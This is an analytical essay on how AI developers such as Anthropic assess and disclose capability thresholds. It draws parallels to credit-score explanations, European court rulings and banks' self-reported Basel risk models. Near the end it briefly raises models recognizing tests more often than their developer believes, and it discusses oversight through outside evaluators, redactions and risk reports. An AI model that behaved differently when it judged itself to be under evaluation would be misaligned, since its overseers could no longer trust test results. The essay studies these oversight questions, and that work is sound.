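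The first part of this argument has good support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. But a one-time change in training methods is a weaker explanation for 2026 if progress has kept accelerating since then.

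Another possibility is that Mythos, a more powerful family of models that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, brought a single large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this explanation defensible based on the public models but untenable given the unreleased ones. dprkay found that combining a jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the graph well. Faster growth in training compute is a less likely cause, since METR was confident that it did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

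AI assistance is probably a large part of the explanation, but one year of data on the steeper line is too little to determine exactly how large.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic had much weaker evidence in February, when it based its conclusion about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that conclusion inadequately supported.

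By August, Anthropic had seen AI speed up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of July 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private edition, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

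That criticism is fair. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, even though its own staff considered it plausible that the company had crossed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

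The published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 in late September, and one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's analysis, which covered more of the unreleased models, raised the estimate to 1.9.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In early November, it warned in its registration statement, the document a company files before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra had no part in the assessment by colleagues at METR and had not seen the redacted evidence.

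Anthropic published another system card on November 9. The next day, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) declared that the threshold had been met. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### How sure is sure enough

A rough calculation, which is neither Anthropic's nor METR's, can indicate how sure a company should be before it acts. Suppose that the logarithm of the true acceleration follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of 1.9. METR's interval runs from ln 1.5 (0.405) to ln 2.8 (1.030). A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.159. The threshold is then

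(ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 = 0.32

standard deviations above the center. That leaves a chance of about 37%, or nearly four in ten, that the true figure is above 2.

If p is this chance, safeguards are worth applying when

p × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

At 37%, a missed crossing therefore has to be at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The table repeats the calculation for other central estimates, assuming the same standard deviation.

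| Central estimate | Chance that the true figure exceeds 2 | Least a missed crossing must cost, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, METR's AECI estimate | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 2.05, the middle of METR's interval on a log scale | 56% | 0.8 times |
| 2.0, METR's overall judgment | 50% | Equal |
| 1.63, dprkay's slope after a one-time jump | 10% | 9 times |
| 1.4, with all developers' models | 1% | About 80 times |

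The choice of data and method matters far more than the gap between 1.9 and 2. Someone who trusts the figure for all developers would act only if they thought a missed crossing was about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, while someone who shares METR's overall judgment would act even if they thought the two were equally bad.

The lender in the earlier example lost 40 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. If missing a crossed threshold were likewise 40 times as bad as adding safeguards unnecessarily, safeguards would be justified at a 2.4% chance of having crossed it, which corresponds to a central estimate of about 1.46 for the acceleration. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card had already put the acceleration above that.

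The right ratio depends on the safeguard. A false alarm that triggers an outside review only takes up staff time and exposes some secrets, so a ratio of 1.7 is easy to justify. Halting a major training run would be far more disruptive, and a company might reasonably want stronger evidence first. The calculation also treats 2 as a sharp boundary, although an acceleration of 2.1 is hardly more dangerous than one of 1.9. And if AECI is a poor measure of overall progress, the interval understates the real uncertainty.

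### What judgment added

In August, when one indicator was at 1.97, Anthropic told the public that it had not reached a factor of 2. In November, when METR's estimate was 1.9, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The two figures come from different calculations, so the lower November figure doesn't show that progress slowed, but together they show that Anthropic did not base its decision on a single number.

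People had to judge what had caused the acceleration and forecast whether it would continue, because AECI could do neither. The forecast was especially useful because a slope becomes clear only after several models have appeared, so a developer that waits for proof of a doubling may learn of it months late. Bank accounting rules changed for a similar reason after the 2008 financial crisis, requiring banks to set money aside for expected loan losses as well as those already incurred.

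The word "expect" also gives Anthropic a lot of freedom, because version 3.4 does not specify how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be. A company that believes AI will automate research could have declared the threshold met years ago, and a more cautious forecaster could wait until the doubling was obvious. The same wording was in force when Anthropic published its August report, so the company could have declared the threshold met then. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

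The share sale may have influenced the timing. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its registration statement, so a company has a strong reason to disclose a threshold it may be about to meet. Some investors may also see faster research as good news. Neither motive makes the declaration wrong, but a company with no plans to sell shares would have had less reason to make it.

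### What changed afterward

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The most demanding measures Anthropic lists for the threshold, such as defenses against the strongest government hackers and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, are among its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is more modest. It includes ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for problems, and regular checks for harmful tendencies in its models. These are mostly public goals that Anthropic had already set, not new duties created by the declaration. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already announced a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organizations.

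A stricter commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Clear evidence about competitors would be hard to find, since OpenAI and Google are building models of similar strength.

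The clearest new duty is outside review, which is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has major redactions. Crossing the threshold therefore mainly brings more scrutiny, and even that is open to interpretation. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold, but the November declaration relied on future models. Anthropic could argue that none of its current models qualifies and that the duty has not yet begun. Under that reading, it could heavily redact the Risk Report that follows August's, due by mid-February 2027, without having to get outside review.

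## How a score is explained to the people it affects

An American lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the main reasons. If an AI developer decides that a model is safe enough to release, the public has to rely on the developer's own reports, which may leave out the evidence that mattered most to the decision. Lenders have been explaining refusals for about fifty years, and the explanations are surprisingly hard to get right even with a simple scorecard.

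### What a refused applicant learns

Two federal laws govern these explanations, known as adverse action notices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days to answer a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the first law is meant to make lending decisions more transparent and protect against discrimination, and the second to alert people to check their credit files.

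*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices under the first law, explains what counts as a reason. The lender must give factors it actually used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if their link to repayment is unclear. It can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. It also can't leave out a principal reason, though the bureau thinks listing more than four is unlikely to help. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

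In other ways the law requires little. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's was too short. It also doesn't have to disclose its cutoff, so she may learn that she scored 575 but not that 608 would have been enough.

### From points to reasons

A scorecard's score is a sum of points, so the reasons for it are easy to produce. One common method subtracts the points an applicant earned on each input from the maximum for that input, then lists the largest shortfalls. Each shortfall has a standard phrase, called a reason code.

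Suppose everyone starts with 450 points, the cutoff is 608, and there are three inputs. The applicant in the table earns 125 points from them, for a score of 575.

| Input | Applicant's points | Most available | Shortfall | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 85 | 110 | 25 | 88 | 3 |
| Card balances | 30 | 70 | 40 | 52 | 22 |
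| Age of oldest account | 10 | 60 | 50 | 22 | 12 |

If her points for each input are compared with the maximum available, the main reason for the refusal is the age of her oldest account. But the bureau's commentary describes a different method, which compares her points with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. By that method, the main reason is her card balances. The commentary also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. In this example, the choice of method affects only the order of the reasons. With 15 inputs and room for four reasons, it could determine whether the lender tells her about her balances.

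Of the reasons for her score, her balances are also the one she can change. Only time will make her oldest account older, but paying down her cards could add as many as 40 points and bring her score to 615, enough for the loan. Reason codes identify what lowered a score but not what would reverse the decision, so neither list includes this.

### When inputs interact

Subtracting points works only if each input has the same effect whatever the others are, which isn't true of many machine-learning models. In those models, a short credit history might matter little for someone with low balances but a lot for someone close to her card limits.

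Suppose a typical approved borrower scores 680. A refused applicant differs from that borrower in three ways. Her short history alone lowers her score by 10 points, her high balances alone by 15, and her recent late payment by 50. The combination of a short history and high balances lowers it by another 60, so she loses 135 points in total and scores 545. An explanation of her score has to assign those extra 60 points somehow.

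One popular method uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The method introduces the three differences one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each one takes off the score. This splits the extra 60 points equally between short history and high balances. Another method starts from her real application, changes one input to match the typical borrower's, and checks how far the score rises.

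| Difference | Points lost, by Shapley value | Points regained by changing only this | New score | Loan at a cutoff of 608? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 50 | 50 | 595 | No |
| High balances | 45 | 75 | 620 | Yes |
| Short history | 40 | 70 | 615 | Yes |

The first method ranks the late payment as her main problem, although the lender would have refused her even without it, and the second ranks it last. Both calculations are correct, but the Shapley values add up to the 135 points she lost, while the other method's figures add up to 195 because it counts the extra 60 twice. A lender could honestly send her either list, and comparing her with a different borrower would change the numbers again.

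### Two circulars and their withdrawal

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of the bureau's two circulars on complex models, states that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that cannot explain a model's refusals therefore cannot lawfully use the model to make them.

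Circular 2023-03 was about Regulation B's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. A lender could not tick the nearest box if it didn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a model lowered someone's credit limit because of particular spending habits, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague a reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, for a total of 67 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its notice said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (quoted in Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

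The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, and the withdrawal did not change either. A lender that uses an opaque model is still taking a legal risk, but the regulator is no longer publicly committed to the view that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty.

### Finding errors in the file

An accurate list of reasons can still rest on false information. Someone who has never paid late but sees "delinquent credit obligations" on a notice has good reason to suspect a mistake. She can get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and dispute any item in it. The bureau that produced the report must usually investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything it can't verify.

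In a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission measured how often such mistakes occur. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About 26% disputed at least one error that could have affected their score, 21% got a correction, and 13% saw their score change. For 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk band, where loans may be cheaper. If the same were true of 200 million Americans with credit files, about 10 million would be in a worse band than they should be.

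In 2015 the commission reported on 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Nearly 70% of them believed that at least some of the information was wrong. Some may have been mistaken, since neither the commission nor the bureaus had fully accurate records.

These figures show that checking a file is worthwhile, but not that notices cause people to check. The participants had volunteered for a study and received expert help, whereas a refused applicant has to order the report, recognize the error and pursue it alone. The evidence that seeing a score affects behavior is better. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, in which those who were emailed reminders that they could view their scores paid late less often. These were regular emails to existing customers, so a single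 notice after a refusal may work less well.

### What European courts require

Unlike American law, European law may require an explanation to cover what would have changed the result. This rule developed through two cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The first, case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. On December 7, 2023, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. People affected by such a decision can ask for a human review, give their side and contest the result. The ruling closed a gap in which the lender could not explain the score and the bureau did not have to. It applies to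 scores that largely determine the outcome, so it probably doesn't cover a score that only prompts a closer look.

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal made little sense to her because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

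The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell the applicant who scored 575 that lower card balances would have raised her score to 615 and secured the loan. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could understand it.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. It rejected an automatic exemption, such as the one in Austrian law.

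### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On March 17, 2026, SCHUFA launched what it calls the world's first completely transparent credit score. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, which the bureau chose from about 250 candidates, according to BIIA. People can look up their points, and *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that they can calculate the score themselves. Because the score is a sum, each criterion's effect is just its points, and there are no joint effects to divide between interacting inputs.

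The court rulings were probably not the only cause. SCHUFA says its older scores dated from 2016 and no longer matched how people shop and borrow, and its chief executive had begun to make the bureau more open before the first ruling.

Companies often use a different score from the one people can check. SCHUFA reports that only about a quarter of the companies that bought its older industry scores have adopted the new one, and it has given them until the end of 2028 to switch. Banks generally need approval from their banking supervisor to do so.

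Early complaints suggest that publishing the points doesn't satisfy everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations, analyzed cases that people brought to consumer advice centers from March to May. One man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts could not understand why he scored only 695. Others lost points for switching to cheaper providers. A customer who wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address was told to buy an official certificate. Staff selected striking cases, so the analysis doesn't show how common these problems are.

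Another complainant asked what his home had to do with his finances. SCHUFA can publish how many points an address is worth, but the justification is a statistical pattern among other people, which he may not find convincing. Some people also said they felt pressure to protect their scores by not switching providers, even when switching made sense. A transparent score is easier to challenge, but it also makes people more aware of what they would gain by adapting their behavior to it.

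### Who needs an explanation of an AI decision

A refused borrower is both the person scored and the person who suffers if the score is wrong. Sending an adverse action notice to an AI model would serve no purpose, and its developer already knows the result from running the tests. Outsiders need the explanation because they could be harmed if the developer has missed a dangerous ability.

People affected by an AI model's score would use an explanation of it differently from a borrower. An independent biologist may notice that a test left out the hardest step in making a pathogen, a hospital can decide whether to rely on the model, and a legislator can judge whether the developer deserves the freedom to make its own decisions about the model. None of them has anything like the borrower's right to dispute an entry in a credit file and get an answer within 30 days.

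AI developers should also give explanations at a different point than lenders do. Lenders explain refusals because applicants want to challenge them. A developer's decision most needs explaining when it is favorable, meaning the developer has concluded that the model is below a capability threshold and can do without stronger safeguards.

### What system cards and risk reports explain

Some system cards already give more detail than a lender's notice. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra printed each biology test's indicative threshold beside the model's score, whereas a lender can keep its cutoff secret.

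At OpenAI, a committee considers all the evidence to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. When a loan officer makes the final decision on a loan, the lender's stated reasons must come from the officer's review. The same principle would require OpenAI's committee to name the evidence that persuaded it and the result that would have changed its mind. OpenAI partly did this when it noted that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about how much Astra helps novices. A full explanation would specify what those studies would have to find.

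Anthropic's Risk Reports contain far more than test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is based on the company's August 2026 report. A list of four reason codes would not have revealed that the filters were off. The same report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been skeptical of these reports but came to value how much they disclose, provided that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

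A long report can still explain an important decision badly. For example, readers of the public August report could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to its AI research threshold. Regulation B does not let a lender tell an applicant only that their score was too low, and telling readers only that a model is "below the threshold" does not explain much more.

A short notice could accompany the long report. For a fictional model, it might read as follows:

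- The model scored 45 on the quick biology test, where 50 would have led to a laboratory trial.
- Testers allowed ten attempts per question and did not train the model for the task.
- A score of 50, or evidence that more attempts would raise the score by 5 points, would have changed the decision not to hold the trial.

Such a notice would fit on half a page and give critics something specific to check. The developer would also find it harder to explain away a score of 52 on the next model. It would work less well for decisions that depend on a forecast, such as Anthropic's in November, but the company could still name the observations that would lead it to withdraw the forecast.

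### How much a redaction removes

An explanation has limited use if the principal reasons are secret, and a lender that withheld most of them would be breaking the law. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR reduced the damage from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its agreement with Anthropic also allowed it to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and to say whether the company had used its right to redact and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers know which interpretation METR chose, but can't tell whether they would have agreed with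 it because they can't see the evidence.

METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 also had redactions, including details of a checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, of METR, said that none of them affected the conclusions. Readers lose much less from redactions like these, however many words are missing.

A report can also leave out evidence without any visible redaction. The part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarized. METR (2026) thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

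### Secrets and who gets to see them

Anthropic gives two general reasons for redacting its risk reports. The text might help someone misuse a model, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", in the words of its pilot report. The second reason leaves the company to judge how much the public would benefit from seeing that information.

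The risk of misuse justifies hiding the details of a test more often than its results. Instructions that helped novices grow a virus should stay secret, but the number of novices who succeeded usually doesn't need to. Preventing gaming is a good reason to hide test questions, but not how many attempts the model had or which tools it used.

Redactions of competitively sensitive information are the hardest to judge. Anthropic says the redactions in METR's November report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing evidence that shows how to speed up AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to warn about, and it could also cost Anthropic money. Outsiders cannot tell which of these concerns led to a particular redaction.

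On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for either the full METR report or a justification of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026) conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

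Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by December 11. The risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that agrees to keep it confidential. Anthropic could still fear a leak, and a parliamentary committee may lack the staff to interpret the data.

Anthropic's preferred remedy is to let outside evaluators see what the public can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. This is better than asking the public to trust the company alone, but Anthropic still decides what the evaluators may publish.

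Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show it to an authority or a judge, who decides what the customer may see. California's SB 53 is weaker. Developers may redact the safety documents that the law requires, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. An official investigating an accident could then compare the public explanation with the unredacted text.

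Until an independent authority makes such decisions for AI, evaluators could at least explain how much their conclusions depend on confidential evidence. Without revealing any figures, METR could say whether it would have reached the same conclusion from the public evidence alone, and what kind of confidential evidence would have reversed it.

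## What happens when regulated firms score themselves

An AI developer usually chooses the tests for its own model, runs them and decides what the results mean. Large banks have been in a similar position since 2007, when regulators began letting them use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they need. Economists have compared those estimates with actual defaults and with each other, which provides good evidence of what firms do when a lower risk score saves them money.

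### Letting banks rate their own loans

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do, but banks find it expensive and usually prefer to hold less. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets international minimums for capital.

Its first agreement, from 1988, put loans into broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted total. A €10 million loan to a company therefore required €800,000 of capital, however risky the company was. Riskier companies paid more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

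The second agreement, Basel II, was meant to fix this. A bank could keep the fixed weights or apply to use its own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then turned that estimate into a risk weight. If the weight was 50%, the €10 million loan required only €400,000 of capital.

In Germany, supervisors had to approve each model. A bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check it every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults.

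### One company, two estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks using the central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Only 45 banks, all large, applied to use their own models, but they accounted for about half of the loans. They switched one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models, which took up to five years. While a bank waited for approval for a portfolio, it still estimated the portfolio's default risks, but those estimates did not affect the bank's capital.

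This made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks, and the first has switched the portfolio containing its loan but the second hasn't yet. Both banks estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default in the next year, but only the first reduces the capital it must hold by estimating low. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. If the second bank put the risk at 0.38%, a typical figure, the first would put it at about 0.27% to 0.30%. For a loan like that, the lower estimate reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

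The loans with lower estimates were no safer. Their losses and interest rates were similar to or higher than those on the other loans, so banks were charging borrowers for risk they did not report to the supervisor. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks' figures were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low.

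None of this requires fraud, because banks had some freedom in building their models and rating new borrowers. They apparently used it in ways that reduced the capital they had to hold. The estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when a portfolio switched, but the problem was worse in new lending. The estimates for 2010 fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, and the mismatch between capital and losses was worse where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

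The understatement was smaller for companies that also had a rating from an outside agency, which supervisors could compare with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1% of the companies had one, so the evidence is thin, but it makes sense that banks would be more careful where a low estimate was easier to spot.

### Fifteen American banks

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one company. From 2010 to 2013, fifteen very large banks reported their own default estimates on 14,870 of these loans, and Plosser and Santos compared each estimate with the median estimate for the same loan.

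Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Their risk estimates were up to one percentage point below those of banks with more capital, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos found evidence against the explanation that some banks hold less capital and report lower risks simply because they are more optimistic. The link between capital and reported risk remained after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks. An optimistic bank should still set interest rates in line with the risks it reports, but low-capital banks' risk estimates explained less of the variation in their interest rates than other banks' estimates did.

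The study is limited because, on average, only 2.4 of the banks reported on each loan. When only two banks report, the median is halfway between their estimates, so it can't show which one is wrong. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found wide disagreement among nine large US banks, but only a few were consistently high or low. Much of the US disagreement may therefore be noise.

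The two main studies also disagree about where the bias is largest. Behn and colleagues found the most bias among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the most among riskier ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the Basel formula, which rises steeply at low risks and then flattens. Because the same explanation is used for opposite results, it isn't strong evidence of a motive. The link with capital is more convincing because both studies found it.

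### Why annual checks were not enough

Default is rare among companies that borrow millions, so a moderate bias in one bank's risk estimates is hard to see in its results. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and reports a yearly default risk of 0.30% on each, but the true risk is 0.38%. It expects 3 defaults a year and will get 3.8 on average. Chance typically moves the number of defaults by about 1.7 in either direction, which hides the difference. The bank would need nearly 19,000 such loans for the difference to be twice the usual variation. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same companies can reveal the bias before any of them default.

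The full German shortfall was larger than this and should have been easier to notice. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them, and supervisors had too few staff to examine every model at once. Plosser and Santos point out that American banks also faced no specified penalty when a model performed badly.

### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's later reforms, known as Basel III, limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Under a rule agreed in December 2017, a bank's risk-weighted total can't be less than 72.5% of the total that the standard weights would give.

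Suppose the standard weight is 100% for every loan a bank makes, while its own models give safe loans 40% and risky ones 90%. If the bank makes only safe loans, it must now use the floor of 72.5% instead of 40%, and it gains nothing by understating the risk further. But it could then replace 65% of its safe loans with risky ones without needing more capital, because its average would only rise to 72.5%. Basel II was supposed to stop banks from taking far more risk with the same capital. The floor also leaves some room for understatement, since a bank with an honest average of 85% could still save capital by reporting 72.5%.

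Behn and colleagues support limits on banks' discretion, but in a brief for the Cato Institute they argue that Basel III still relies on banks' models and makes the rules even more complex. They would prefer simpler, more transparent rules. Their evidence shows that the complex rules failed to measure risk properly. But they did not weigh the capital shortfall against the reform's possible benefits, such as more lending, so the evidence doesn't establish that simple rules would do better overall.

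An equivalent floor for AI would require a minimum set of safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whatever its test results. Developers would then gain less from a low score on a danger test, but more harmless models would have safeguards they don't need.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

American supervisors also tried to control how banks build and check their models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. It covered credit scoring and many other uses of models.

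Under the guidance, a bank that builds a new scorecard for car loans should write down its purpose, the data and methods used, and why they suit that purpose. Once the scorecard is in use, staff should monitor whether applicants still resemble the people in the original data, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. People who did not build the scorecard should then look for its weaknesses. The guidance called this "effective challenge", and it depended on the critics having a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed.

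The last condition is easy to neglect. A reviewer may notice that the scorecard was built entirely on loans from good years, but the review does not reduce the bank's risk if the head of car lending can ignore the objection.

It is hard to tell how well the guidance worked. Most of Plosser and Santos's data came from after April 2011, so the guidance evidently did not stop low-capital banks from reporting lower risks. But the study did not test the guidance's effect, and the bias might have been worse without it.

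### The guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on how examiners should assess credit scoring models.

The new version still discusses development, testing, monitoring, validation and governance. But it sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

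The regulators cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as reasons. They wanted each bank's practices to reflect its size and the risk from its models. They also plan to ask for public comments on model risk, especially the risk from banks' use of AI. The change is sensible for small banks. A rural lender that buys one scorecard doesn't need a national bank's validation department, and the OCC had already told such lenders in 2025 that they didn't have to validate models every year.

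The change is harder to justify for large banks. An employee who wanted to delay a profitable but flawed model could once warn executives that examiners would object, and executives now have less reason to heed that warning. The 2011 guidance was not law either, and supervisors can still act against unsafe banking practices, but it is easier to prove that a practice was unsafe after it has caused losses. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is also awkward, because basic principles such as independent review don't depend on how a model works. It is still reasonable not to write detailed rules for technology that changes every few months.

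### AI developers have more freedom than the banks did

The German banks that understated their risks were under much closer supervision than any AI developer.

| | German bank with its own default model | Developer of an advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method | The bank, within rules about what to estimate | Mostly the developer |
| Who approves it | The bank supervisor | The developer's own leadership |
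| Record required before use | Three years of internal use | None |
| What outsiders can compare it with | Other banks' estimates for the same company, and actual defaults | A few shared tests, and no record of catastrophes |
| What a low score saves | Capital | The cost of safeguards, and delays to release |

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is an example of self-assessment. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend, bases its argument on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment of a kind the company hasn't detected is very unlikely, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic wrote the claims, collected the evidence and judged whether that evidence was good enough. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed the assessment, and the section includes its review. To Anthropic's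 credit, the section also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

No published study seems to show that AI developers understate danger the way banks understated default risk. This would be hard to test because different developers rarely assess the same model. They could arrange to do so, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models. If a developer regularly scored its own models as less dangerous than other testers did, that would be a reason to suspect the kind of bias that Plosser and Santos found.

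### What METR could tell from Anthropic's report

For now, the main check on such assessments is a review by outsiders the company invites. METR published one on October 20, 2026, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

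METR worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

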